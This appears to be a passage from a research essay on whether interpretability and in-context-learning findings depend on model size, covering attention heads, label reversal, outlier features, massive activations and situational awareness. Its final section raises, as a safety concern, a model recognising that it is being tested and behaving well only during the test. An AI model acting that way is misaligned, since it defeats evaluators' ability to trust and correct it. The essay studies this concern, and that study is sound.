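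They first checked whether induction heads and function-vector heads were distinct by comparing the top 2% of heads on each measure. In seven of the 12 models, the two lists had no heads in common. In the other five, 5–15% of the heads were on both. The scores were still related. A typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector measure.

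This relationship had confounded earlier experiments. Like other researchers, Yin and Steinhardt first found that removing the top induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. (They "removed" a head by replacing its output with its average over all the tasks, which deletes what the head contributes to any particular prompt.) But some of those induction heads were also function-vector heads. They therefore repeated the experiment, leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when removing induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads in place when removing function-vector heads.

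In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still badly reduced accuracy. This gap widened as models grew. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

The exclusions are imperfect because a head just outside the top 2% may still do some of both jobs. But this applies to both kinds of removal, so it can't easily explain why only one did damage. The result at 70 million parameters is less reliable. That model has 48 heads, so its "top 2%" is a single head, and the model probably does few of the tasks well enough to have much accuracy to lose. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small to form proper function-vector heads.

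The heads' function-vector scores showed no clear trend with model size, although one might expect higher scores in large models if those models rely more on function-vector heads. The highest scores were in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, whose individual heads are unusually wide, and Llama 2 had some of the lowest.

### The metric mattered more than the size

Yin and Steinhardt list three differences between their work and the earlier studies (the metric, the overlap between the two kinds of head, and model size) and conclude that the metric mattered most. On their account, extrapolating from small models was not the main reason Olsson's team was wrong about large ones, although the team's strongest evidence came from tiny transformers.

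Their data support this. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although that gap narrowed with size. For few-shot accuracy, the ranking was reversed. Changing the metric can therefore reverse the result within a single model. Changing the size while keeping few-shot accuracy as the metric has a weaker effect. Function-vector heads range from roughly level with induction heads to far ahead of them, and induction heads don't clearly lead at any size.

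The two metrics differ because most of what helps a model predict the 500th token of a web page has little to do with learning a task. For instance, names and phrases recur, and an induction head is well suited to exploiting this repetition. It is less obviously suited to a prompt whose examples don't contain the answer to the last question.

Most of the disagreement therefore came from confusing two meanings of "in-context learning". Olsson and colleagues are only partly to blame, because they described both meanings, said which one they had chosen, and noted that it doesn't isolate specific behaviours. But they did assume that the two go together on average. Once other papers began citing induction heads as the mechanism of in-context learning, readers couldn't tell which meaning was intended. Citations caused a similar problem in Bowman's reading-comprehension case by leaving out a qualification.

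In models below 160 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that neither kind of removal changed the token-loss difference much more than removing random heads did, although Olsson's team had seen the largest effects in small models. The results might differ because Olsson's clearest cases had only attention layers, or because Yin and Steinhardt kept the overlapping heads in place, but nobody has shown that either explains the discrepancy.

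Small and large models still differ once the definitions are sorted out, though by less. Induction heads seem to contribute something to few-shot learning at 70 million parameters and almost nothing above a billion. A group that studied only the smallest Pythia would have missed this. Two university researchers corrected a company's claim using models that anyone can download. They did not need industrial hardware, because a 7-billion-parameter model fits on one data-centre GPU and removing heads only requires running it.

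### Training time and training recipe

Which heads matter also depends on how long a model has trained, not only on its size. Yin and Steinhardt looked at eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 (roughly 2 billion tokens), and function-vector heads at around step 16,000 (roughly 34 billion tokens). Many of the eventual function-vector heads began as induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour, while no head changed in the opposite direction.

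Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why some heads seem to switch from induction to function vectors. Induction may be a simple method that models learn early and replace once they have a better one. Or these heads may be doing several jobs at once, so that their induction scores fall as they take on more. They favour the first explanation because removing function-vector heads that had low induction scores still hurt accuracy. To help settle the matter, they suggest suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form.

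A researcher who stops training a model after 10 billion tokens will find induction heads but hardly any function-vector heads, and might mistakenly blame the model's size. Even a small laboratory can avoid this mistake by training for longer. Training a 160-million-parameter model on 34 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the compute used for the 1-billion-parameter run in the earlier table.

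How a model acquires its layers also matters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of model with a depth of 36 layers. One was an ordinary model with about 3 billion parameters. Another began shallow and grew during training by duplicating its middle layers. The third passed its input through the same block of layers twice, reaching the same depth with fewer parameters. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

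Removing the top-ranked induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, though function-vector heads remained important. In the grown model, the strongest induction heads were mostly copies of heads that had formed while the network was still shallow. So two models of the same depth, trained on the same text, can rely on induction heads to different degrees.

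### Examples that contradict what the model has learned

Size makes a more visible difference when the examples are wrong. Min and colleagues (2022) reported that randomly labelling a model's examples barely hurt its performance, which suggested that models use examples mainly to recognise a familiar task and make little use of the answers. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* by reversing the labels, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". A model that relies on its pretraining still calls good reviews positive, while one that learns from the examples reverses its answers and scores below 50%, because the team scored answers against the true labels.

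The team used six tasks with two possible answers each, 16 examples per answer, and 100 test questions per task. Average accuracy with every label reversed was as follows:

| Models | Parameters | Accuracy with all labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million to 175 billion | No clear fall below 50% |
| PaLM | 8, 62 and 540 billion | As low as 31% |
| Flan-PaLM (PaLM tuned to follow instructions) | 8, 62 and 540 billion | No fall below 50% |
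| text-davinci-002, from OpenAI | Not published | 22.5% |

Text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% when the examples had correct labels. When the labels were flipped, reversing every answer would have lowered its score to 9.7%, and it fell most of the way there. The PaLM results are the best evidence that size matters, because the three PaLM models shared their training data and procedure. The team concluded that overriding prior knowledge is an emergent ability.

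A second experiment replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so a model could answer only by learning from the examples. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters did no better than chance, while the version with 540 billion did much better.

The results for GPT-3 and Flan-PaLM complicate this conclusion. GPT-3's largest version has 175 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the middle PaLM, yet it never reversed its answers. The team classified all GPT-3 models as "small" because they behaved like small models, which makes the claim about size partly circular. Instruction tuning prevented the reversal in PaLM even at 540 billion parameters. It also raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy with meaningless labels by 9.6 percentage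 points, almost matching the untuned 62-billion-parameter model. On one of the six tasks, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, small models reversed their answers too, perhaps because they had no strong prior associations to override.

Scoring by accuracy may also make the change look more sudden than it is, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued for other abilities. The probabilities of the two labels would show whether small models shift towards the labels in the examples without reversing their answers.

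Subject to these reservations, this is the clearest case here of an effect that changes with model size. Small and large models both improve when a prompt contains good examples, so a researcher who tested only good examples would see no difference in kind. Tests with bad examples show that the smaller models were getting most of their answers from prior knowledge. These tests require only a model's answers, so researchers can run them through a commercial service.

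### Does covering more features explain it?

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, tried to explain such results mathematically. They analysed a transformer with one attention layer that learns to predict a number from examples in its prompt. They represented model size by r, the number of features of the input that the model can use. They proved that the best small model keeps the most important features and ignores the rest, while a larger one also uses minor features. If the task depends only on the important ones, the extra features bring in nothing but noise:

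extra error of the larger model ≈ (r_large − r_small) / M × (signal + label noise)

Here M is the number of examples in the prompt, and signal and label noise are variances. With 16 examples and both variances equal to 1, going from 4 features to 12 adds 8/16 × 2 = 1 to the squared error, which equals the signal variance. If the task does depend on the minor features, the larger model gains from using them, so size is a trade-off. A second proof, for a two-layer model on a different problem, supports a similar conclusion.

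Shi's team then ran reversed-label tests on Llama models with 3, 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using five language tasks. Larger models did better with correct labels but lost more accuracy as the share of reversed labels rose. The team also added an irrelevant sentence to each prompt and measured attention in the final layer. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters mostly attended to the relevant sentence, while the 70-billion-parameter version attended to both sentences.

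This may explain why irrelevant or random material distracts large models, but it doesn't explain the reversal. Unlike random labels, labels that are all reversed contain a consistent pattern, and a model that follows them has learned something from the prompt. In the regression model, the prediction is proportional to the labels in the examples, so if every label changes sign, the prediction does too, whether r is 4 or 12. The toy model has no prior knowledge of the task to fall back on, whereas small language models were found to fall back on theirs.

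### Gradient descent in toy transformers

The third and most ambitious account is that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce the error. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) argued that a transformer reading examples in a prompt carries out this procedure on a small model represented in its activations, without changing its own parameters.

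The basic idea takes only a little algebra. Suppose the examples are pairs (x, y) and the internal model predicts y = w × x, starting from w = 0. One step of gradient descent on N examples changes the prediction for a new input to

prediction = (learning rate / N) × sum of y_i × (x_i × new x)

An attention layer without softmax can make the same prediction as a linear model trained with one step of gradient descent. Suppose the model starts with a weight of zero and sees the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a learning rate of 0.4. To predict the answer for a new input of 3, we can multiply each old input by the new one, weight the old answers by these products, and add them up, which gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Multiplying by 0.2, the learning rate divided by the number of examples, gives 6, which is correct for the rule "double it". In the attention layer, the new input is the query, the old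 inputs are the keys, and the old answers are the values. "Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" (von Oswald et al.) showed that suitable parameters make a layer do exactly this calculation. It also reported that small attention-only transformers learned the same solution when trained on simple regression problems.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested whether in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent in a model trained on ordinary text. They gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples in a prompt, separately fine-tuned it on the same examples by gradient descent, and compared the outputs on four language tasks. The outputs should match if the two kinds of learning are equivalent.

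Prompting and fine-tuning did not behave alike in LLaMA. Their ten most likely next tokens overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 36–49% accuracy, depending on the task, and it took 512 examples to reach 65–75%, which was comparable to what prompting achieved with a handful. The order of the examples in the prompt also affected LLaMA's answers considerably, though it would make no difference to ordinary gradient descent, which averages over all the examples. Nor did LLaMA's parameters match the hand-built solution, which would need more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero. Far fewer of them are close to zero.

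This is good evidence against the literal claim that in-context learning equals fine-tuning, but it is less conclusive about a model hidden inside the network. Shen's team tried updating only the value parameters of one middle or one late layer, but could not search every possible subset of parameters. The argument from order is also weaker here. A transformer that reads from left to right mixes the first example into its representation of the second, so gradient descent on those representations could also depend on order. The team described the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

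The toy transformers misled more because of their training data than because of their size. They had trained only on sequences of regression examples, while LLaMA trained on text that rarely takes that form. Shen and colleagues reported that prompting and gradient descent differed from each other in models of various sizes. A small language model trained on ordinary text would probably have been a better guide to LLaMA than a huge transformer trained on regression. This too is mainly an error of definition, because the two groups of researchers used "in-context learning" for abilities that arise in different ways.

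Size may still matter among toy models. According to Shen's team, Akyürek and colleagues found that only small toy transformers behaved like gradient descent, while bigger ones came closer to the exact best-fit solution. Von Oswald's team argued that bigger ones still use gradient descent but transform the data first. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify examples by kernel gradient descent, a variant of the same method.

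### Models above 7 billion parameters

The removal experiments that settled most of the argument about attention heads stop at 7 billion parameters, and the evidence above that size is more scattered. Todd's team showed that function vectors work in models with 20 and 70 billion parameters, and *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) builds them for Llama 2 13B and for newer models such as Llama 3.1 8B. But these results concern what function vectors can do when someone inserts them. A 2023 study by Bansal and colleagues examined a 66-billion-parameter model, but Yin and Steinhardt list it among the experiments that linked induction heads to few-shot accuracy without separating out the heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector heads.

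Other recent work suggests that an explanation based on two competing kinds of head is too simple. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is off by one, such as 1 + 1 = 3. It traced the answer to heads that each supply part of an "add one" operation. Their arrangement resembles induction but copies a function instead of a token. A similar mechanism appeared in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. None of these heads were function-vector heads by Todd's definition, so that definition doesn't cover every way a model learns a task from examples.

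Larger models may also have alternatives to induction heads, even on tasks where those heads ought to be essential. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict artificial sequences by picking up their patterns. Removing all the identified induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the search may have missed some induction heads in the largest model.

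A university group could extend Yin and Steinhardt's comparison to Llama 2 70B. The slowest part would be finding the function-vector heads, because each of the model's 5,120 heads must be tested separately. Testing every head on 26 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and roughly 100 tokens per prompt, would take 1.3 billion tokens and about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, or four to five days on four A100s at 40% of their rated speed.

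## Are massive activations a product of scale?

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it reads. The list has thousands of entries in a large model, and each layer adds to their values. Each position in the list is called a hidden dimension. Most values stay small, but in some dimensions they are many times larger, and a dimension where this happens across many tokens and layers is called an outlier feature. In 2022 researchers reported that outlier features spread to every layer of a model at around 6.7 billion parameters. If this transition depends on size alone, it is a missing effect, and few university groups could investigate it by changing how the models are trained.

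### Why one large value spoils the rounding

Outlier features became a practical concern because of quantization, which means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. An 8-bit integer can hold whole numbers from −127 to 127. The simplest method scales a block of numbers so that the largest just fits:

stored integer = round(127 × value / largest absolute value in the block)

Reversing the scaling recovers an approximation of each number. The table shows the results for four ordinary values, first on their own and then with a value of 60 in the same block.

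| Original value | Stored without the 60 | Recovered | Stored with the 60 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21 | 0.198 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −53 | −0.501 | −1 | −0.47 |
| 0.8 | 85 | 0.803 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 1.2 | 127 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.42 |

The 60 itself survives perfectly, but the other values now have to share a handful of levels about 0.47 apart, and the smallest disappears.

Giving each token its own scale doesn't solve this, because an outlier feature is large for most tokens. Giving each dimension its own scale would isolate the outlier, but matrix multiplication adds up products across dimensions, and nothing can undo the different scales after that.

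Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, avoided the problem by keeping any dimension that contains a value above 6 in 16 bits and the rest in 8 bits. Models with up to 13 billion parameters had at most seven such dimensions, so using 16 bits for them takes almost no extra memory. The next table gives perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on web text. Lower perplexity is better.

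| Parameters | Full precision | 8 bits, one scale per block | 8 bits, one scale per token and per column of weights | As before, with outlier dimensions at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 87.76 | 35.84 | 25.83 |
| 1.3 billion | 15.91 | 16.55 | 16.82 | 15.93 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.98 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 14.13 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 16.48 | 12.45 |

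With either of the simpler 8-bit methods, the 13-billion-parameter model does worse than the 6.7-billion-parameter one. Dettmers and colleagues wanted to explain this failure. But these methods degrade the smallest model even more, so trouble with 8-bit rounding isn't confined to large models.

### The jump at 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier feature if its values reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. They chose 6 because quantization no longer degraded the model once they treated all larger values separately. They set the two percentages so that their smallest model would have exactly one outlier feature.

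As model size increased from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions with outliers rose from 35% to 75%. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values in only six dimensions. The model depends on these dimensions. Setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%.

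The team examined four GPT-2 models from OpenAI, five models from Meta, and EleutherAI's GPT-J. The jump appears between GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter model. That 12% increase in parameters is very small for such a large change. Using models from several developers was a sensible precaution against software bugs, but it means that training data and settings changed along with size between these two models.

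The team's other plot is also evidence against a size threshold. When they arranged the same models by perplexity instead of parameter count, the share of affected layers rose smoothly. The number of outlier features increased steadily as perplexity fell, but not steadily with size. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that "there is nothing sudden about emergence" here, and suggested that trends in smaller models might reveal the shift in advance. As with the exam scores that Du and colleagues studied, loss was a better predictor than parameter count.

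### Training models without the problem

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, tested whether training settings could prevent the damage. The team, at the AI company Cohere, started from a puzzling comparison. Meta's OPT-175B deteriorated badly under simple 8-bit quantization, but BLOOM-176B, an open model of almost the same size, held up well. They trained models of one architecture from scratch and varied four settings:

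- Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero during training. At 0.1, quantization lowered a 6-billion-parameter model's average test score by 0.09%. At 0.001, it lowered the score by 1.36%.
- Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. More dropout led to more damage.
- Gradient clipping limits the size of the gradient. It reduced the damage when weight decay was low.
- The number format also mattered. Of the two common 16-bit formats, bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes than fp16, and models trained in bf16 lost less.

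They then trained models with 410 million, 6 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters using the best combination of settings (weight decay of 0.1, no dropout, gradient clipping at 1, and bf16). Quantization barely affected the largest model's performance, though the paper's figures disagree slightly, ranging from a 0.26% loss to a 0.08% gain. OPT-66B had lost about 42% on three of the same tests.

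A 52-billion-parameter model therefore doesn't have to break when rounded to 8 bits. The experiments only partly explain why OPT does. The largest loss reported for a 6-billion-parameter variant is 1.73%, far short of OPT's collapse, so other differences probably contribute. The team also measured the damage from quantization more directly than it measured the outliers. Dettmers' threshold of 6 was too high for the team's models, and adjusted versions of his outlier count didn't clearly track the damage.

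Critics of small-model research could also cite Ahmadian and colleagues, who first tried their comparisons at 410 million parameters, saw hardly any damage, and moved up to 6 billion to get differences worth studying. By the 6-times rule, each 6-billion-parameter variant took up to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, slightly less than the 1-billion-parameter run in the earlier table. An academic group could train one variant in about a month on four A100s, but the comparison needed about ten variants.

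A different measure made it possible to start much smaller. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, who work at ETH Zürich and the University of Geneva, replaced the fixed cut-off with kurtosis:

kurtosis = (average of s⁴) / (average of s²)²

Here s is the typical size of the values in one dimension, and the averages run over all dimensions. If every dimension is equally large, kurtosis is 1. In a hidden state with 1,000 dimensions, making one of them 10 times larger than the others gives a kurtosis of about 9, and making it 30 times larger gives about 225. Kurtosis works for models of any size because it depends only on relative size. Researchers using it found that outlier features develop during the training of ordinary transformers with about 130 million parameters.

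The team traced the outliers to an interaction between two standard choices: the normalization layer in each transformer block and the Adam family of training algorithms, which gives every parameter its own step size. They removed the normalization layers and compensated by shrinking what each block adds to the hidden state and by normalizing queries and keys, the remedy Wortsman's team had tested for unstable attention. Replacing Adam with SOAP, which rotates the parameters' coordinates before giving each its own step size, greatly reduced outliers even in standard blocks.

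Much of this work fitted an academic budget. The initial 1.2-billion-parameter models trained for 24 hours on four A100s and reached the same perplexity, 13.9, with either block. At 7 billion parameters, just above the supposed transition, average kurtosis exceeded 600 with the standard block but stayed below 10 with the changed one, at matching loss. Each 7-billion-parameter run took about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP, equivalent to six days on four A100s at 40% of their rated speed. These runs covered only 6 billion tokens, so the losses might have diverged with more training, although they stayed close when the team trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 90 billion tokens.

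The two studies' results on dropout conflict. Ahmadian's team found that more dropout made quantization worse at 6 billion parameters. In the 125-million-parameter models that He and colleagues trained, removing dropout increased kurtosis in all three designs they tried. If size explains the difference, then research that casts doubt on the importance of size contains a vanishing effect. But the studies also used different data, architectures and measures, and neither shows which difference is responsible.

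### Massive activations and attention sinks

Massive activations are far more extreme than outlier features. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) defines a massive activation as a single number in the hidden state that exceeds 100 in magnitude and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. When Llama 2 7B processes a short sentence, a layer's hidden states contain about 40,000 numbers, of which at most four are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. These activations occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly after the second layer and last until shortly before the output.

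Massive activations, which occur at very few tokens, are easy to confuse with outlier features, which are large at many tokens. Sun's team found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none in the same dimension as a massive activation. Evidence about what causes one therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest activation in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting the massive activations to zero in a single layer cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75% and made its perplexity infinite. Setting them to their averages left accuracy at 68.94%. The model's performance depends on these activations, but they carry almost no information about the text. Sun and colleagues compare them to a bias term, the constant b in y = Wx + b.

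They act on the model through attention:

1. Before attention, a normalization layer divides each token's values by their root mean square. With 4,096 dimensions and two massive values of 2,557 and −1,507, the divisor is about 46. An ordinary value of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004, while the largest remains at 55. Almost everything that distinguished this token from others is lost.
2. The token's key then gets slightly positive scores from other tokens' queries, while most ordinary pairs of tokens get negative ones. Softmax turns this difference into most of the attention weight.
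3. The value that the head copies from this token is nearly the same in every text, so the head adds roughly the same constant at every position.

An attention sink is a token that draws heavy attention while carrying little information. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. A sink can take that weight without mixing in irrelevant information.

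If massive activations stand in for a missing bias, adding one should make them unnecessary. Sun's team trained GPT-2 Small with an extra learnable key and value in each attention head. Massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2, which did develop them. GPT-2 Small was therefore large enough both to show the effect and to test a way of removing it. The team wrote that limited computing resources kept them from trying the change on larger models.

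### A definition that leaves out small models

The cut-off of 100 suits large models and excludes some small ones before anyone looks at how they behave. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, ran into this when they examined nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In the smallest, the largest activations stay well below 100 and reach only 83 times the median, so the model fails both parts of Sun's definition. It nevertheless has a few values that tower over the rest, as in larger models. The team therefore dropped the cut-offs and measured

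ratio = largest absolute activation / median absolute activation

By the end of training, the largest activation magnitude was 83 times the median at 14 million parameters, 2,350 times at 1.4 billion and 3,200 times at 12 billion. In half a million values drawn from a normal distribution, the largest magnitude would typically be about 7 times the median, so even 83 is well beyond chance.

Most of the growth happened at sizes that universities can train. The ratio grew 28-fold between 14 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but only 1.4-fold from there to 12 billion. The spikes also depend on training time. They are absent before training, and in the middle layers they were usually still growing when training ended. Comparing a briefly trained small model with a fully trained large one would therefore exaggerate the effect of size.

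A high ratio doesn't prove that a value has the same function in a small model as in a large one. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, tested what these values do by removing them. Zeroing the six largest activations in Pythia-160M cut its next-token accuracy from 41% to 21%, while zeroing six random ones made almost no difference. Removing four massive activations from a small GPT trained on Shakespeare cut its accuracy from 63% to 26%.

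The same team found massive activations in small vision transformers, a simple network that classifies handwritten digits, and ResNet18, an image network. ResNet18 has no attention layers, so attention sinks can't explain its massive activations. The team proposes that very large values move a network's internal representations away from the boundaries where its output changes, which makes small, deliberate changes to the input less likely to alter the output. During training, this robustness increased as massive activations grew.

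Magnitudes grew with model size within the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, but the small networks don't fit this pattern. The largest values were around 15,000 in ResNet18, 6,000 in the small GPT and 2,000 in a small vision transformer. ResNet18 has only about 11 million parameters, yet its largest values are similar to those Sun's team reported for Llama 2 70B. Raw magnitude depends on architecture and training as well as size.

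Fahradyan and colleagues also use "massive activation" more loosely than Sun's team. In the digit-reading network, the large values appear in different places for different digits, so they carry information about the input. In the small GPT and Pythia, they occur at every token, which makes them look more like outlier features. The results show that extreme values are common in small networks, but not that all of them act as constant biases.

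### Small-scale explanations tested on large models

Small models have also provided much of the evidence about why attention sinks form. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu and colleagues (2024) found sinks even in small models, then trained their own to see which choices mattered. Sinks emerged once a model had trained effectively on enough data. When the team replaced softmax with a sigmoid function that weights each token independently, sinks did not emerge in models with up to a billion parameters. The weights no longer had to add up to 1, so a head could give every token a weight near zero.

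Sun's team describes a sink as adding a useful constant to the head's output, while Gu's team thinks it mostly absorbs surplus attention and contributes little. Sun's team found that adding a key and value fixed at zero did not remove massive activations from GPT-2. That result is limited evidence against Gu's account, because a key fixed at zero always scores zero, so the model couldn't learn how strongly it should attract attention. A learnable key with a value of zero is a fairer test.

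Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, studied transformers with one to three layers on an artificial task. Most tokens depended only on the token before, but after certain trigger tokens, the correct continuation was a copy of the token that preceded the trigger. An attention head was useful only at the triggers, where it attended to the preceding token. Elsewhere it was dormant and put its attention on the first token, whose value shrank until it added almost nothing. The two effects reinforced each other, because a token that adds nothing is a better place to put unused attention, and more unused attention pushes its value closer to zero.

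The toy task yielded predictions that the team could check in Llama and OLMo models, where many heads also switched between active and dormant states. One head in Llama 2 7B was active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text. In the toy setting, replacing softmax reduced the extreme values, and so did replacing Adam with a simpler training algorithm. The Adam result agrees with the Zürich and Geneva team's finding on outlier features.

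If dormant heads cause sinks, a head with an off switch shouldn't need one. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team tested such a switch in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*:

head output = gate × sum of (attention weight × value)

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from the current token. The team compared variants on dense models with 1.7 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models (DeepSeek-V3's type) with 15 billion, training on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. A single 1.7-billion-parameter run of that length takes about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, 20 times the compute of the 1-billion-parameter run. The gate greatly reduced both attention sinks and massive activations and slightly improved performance. The team later built the gate into its Qwen3-Next models.

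Bondarenko and colleagues proposed a related gate in 2023, and experiments by He and colleagues show why the gate still needed testing at scale. With the original settings, the gate lowered the kurtosis of a 125-million-parameter model from 25.6 to 4.5. Without dropout, which many large models don't use, kurtosis fell only from 46.7 to 28.8. The gate was promising in small experiments, but its effect depended on training settings that large runs might not share.

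### What does depend on size

Extreme values and the mechanisms behind them can occur in small models, though within a model family the values usually grow with model size. The practical harm is harder to classify because it also depends on the quantization method. With the same simple 8-bit method, the perplexity of the standard 125-million-parameter model in the Zürich and Geneva study rose from 16.0 to 63.4, though the result varied widely between repetitions. When the changed block was combined with SOAP, perplexity rose only from 14.71 to 14.87. A researcher with a single GPU can therefore reproduce both the damage and a way to prevent it.

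A better rounding method hides the problem in small models. The best older method that Dettmers and colleagues compared shifts values as well as scaling them, which uses more of the 8-bit range when outliers all have the same sign. It raised perplexity by less than 0.1 at every size up to 6.7 billion parameters, but by about 1.0 at 13 billion. A laboratory that tested it only on small models would have had good reason to recommend it, but the recommendation would have been wrong for the larger models that most need quantization.

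Checking a quantization method on a large model takes little compute, because it only requires running the model, and one with 13 billion parameters fits on a single data-centre GPU. A group can work out on small models why outliers form and how to prevent them, then try its quantization method on the largest open-weight model it can load. Showing that a new training recipe still prevents outliers at 52 billion parameters takes far more compute, since Ahmadian's team needed about 20 days on 2,048 TPU cores to train a single model of that size.

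## Can situational awareness be studied in small models?

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its use of that knowledge. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards. It also looks like something small models would lack, since a model with a few hundred million parameters can barely hold a conversation, let alone work out who is testing it and why. That would fit Anthropic's argument that the most serious safety problems may arise only in systems near human level.

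### The parts of situational awareness

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) calls a model situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build and test models like it, can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. The last condition is needed because someone can know a fact without knowing that it applies to them. For example, a man with amnesia might read in a newspaper that a certain actor needs daily medication, and take none because he doesn't know that he is the actor.

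This definition covers too much to test at once, so researchers measure parts of it. One part is a model's knowledge of facts about itself, such as that it is a language model. Another is evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. A third is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses something it learned in training that isn't mentioned in the prompt.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, released by Laine and colleagues in 2024, was the first broad test of situational awareness in language models. It has seven categories of task and more than 13,000 questions, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). Models report facts about themselves, recognise text they wrote, identify their setting and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge, as *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes. Most later work on model size uses a subset of 200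 prompts from evaluations and 200 from ordinary use. The model has to classify each prompt as one or the other, so guessing scores 50%.

### Using facts that are not in the prompt

Berglund's team studied out-of-context reasoning because they hoped to find an ingredient of situational awareness that improves smoothly with model size and so could serve as an early warning. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training text contained no examples of the chatbots' replies. They then asked the models, in English, how Pangolin would answer an ordinary question. To pass, a model had to reply in German, although the prompt didn't mention German.

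Even GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters failed at first. It scored at most 6% after training on 300 identical copies of each description, compared with 2% before, and the team attributed the difference to noise. When it was trained on 300 paraphrases instead, it scored 17%. Adding worked examples from three other chatbots raised the scores further. Anyone who had tried only identical copies would have concluded that no GPT-3 model had the ability.

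The table gives accuracy for four sizes of GPT-3 with paraphrases and worked examples, on one of the test prompts.

| Parameters | Average over seven tasks | Reciting a fixed sentence | Giving the opposite of a word | Giving a country's calling code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.3 billion | 14% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 6.7 billion | 29% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| 175 billion | 37% | 100% | 70% | 60% |

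The average score rises steadily with model size, as the team had hoped, but scores on the individual tasks do not. The two smallest models earned nearly all their points by reciting one memorised sentence. They scored zero on the opposites and calling-code tasks, where the ability appeared somewhere between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. All-or-nothing scoring may exaggerate these jumps, and a small model may simply not know many calling codes.

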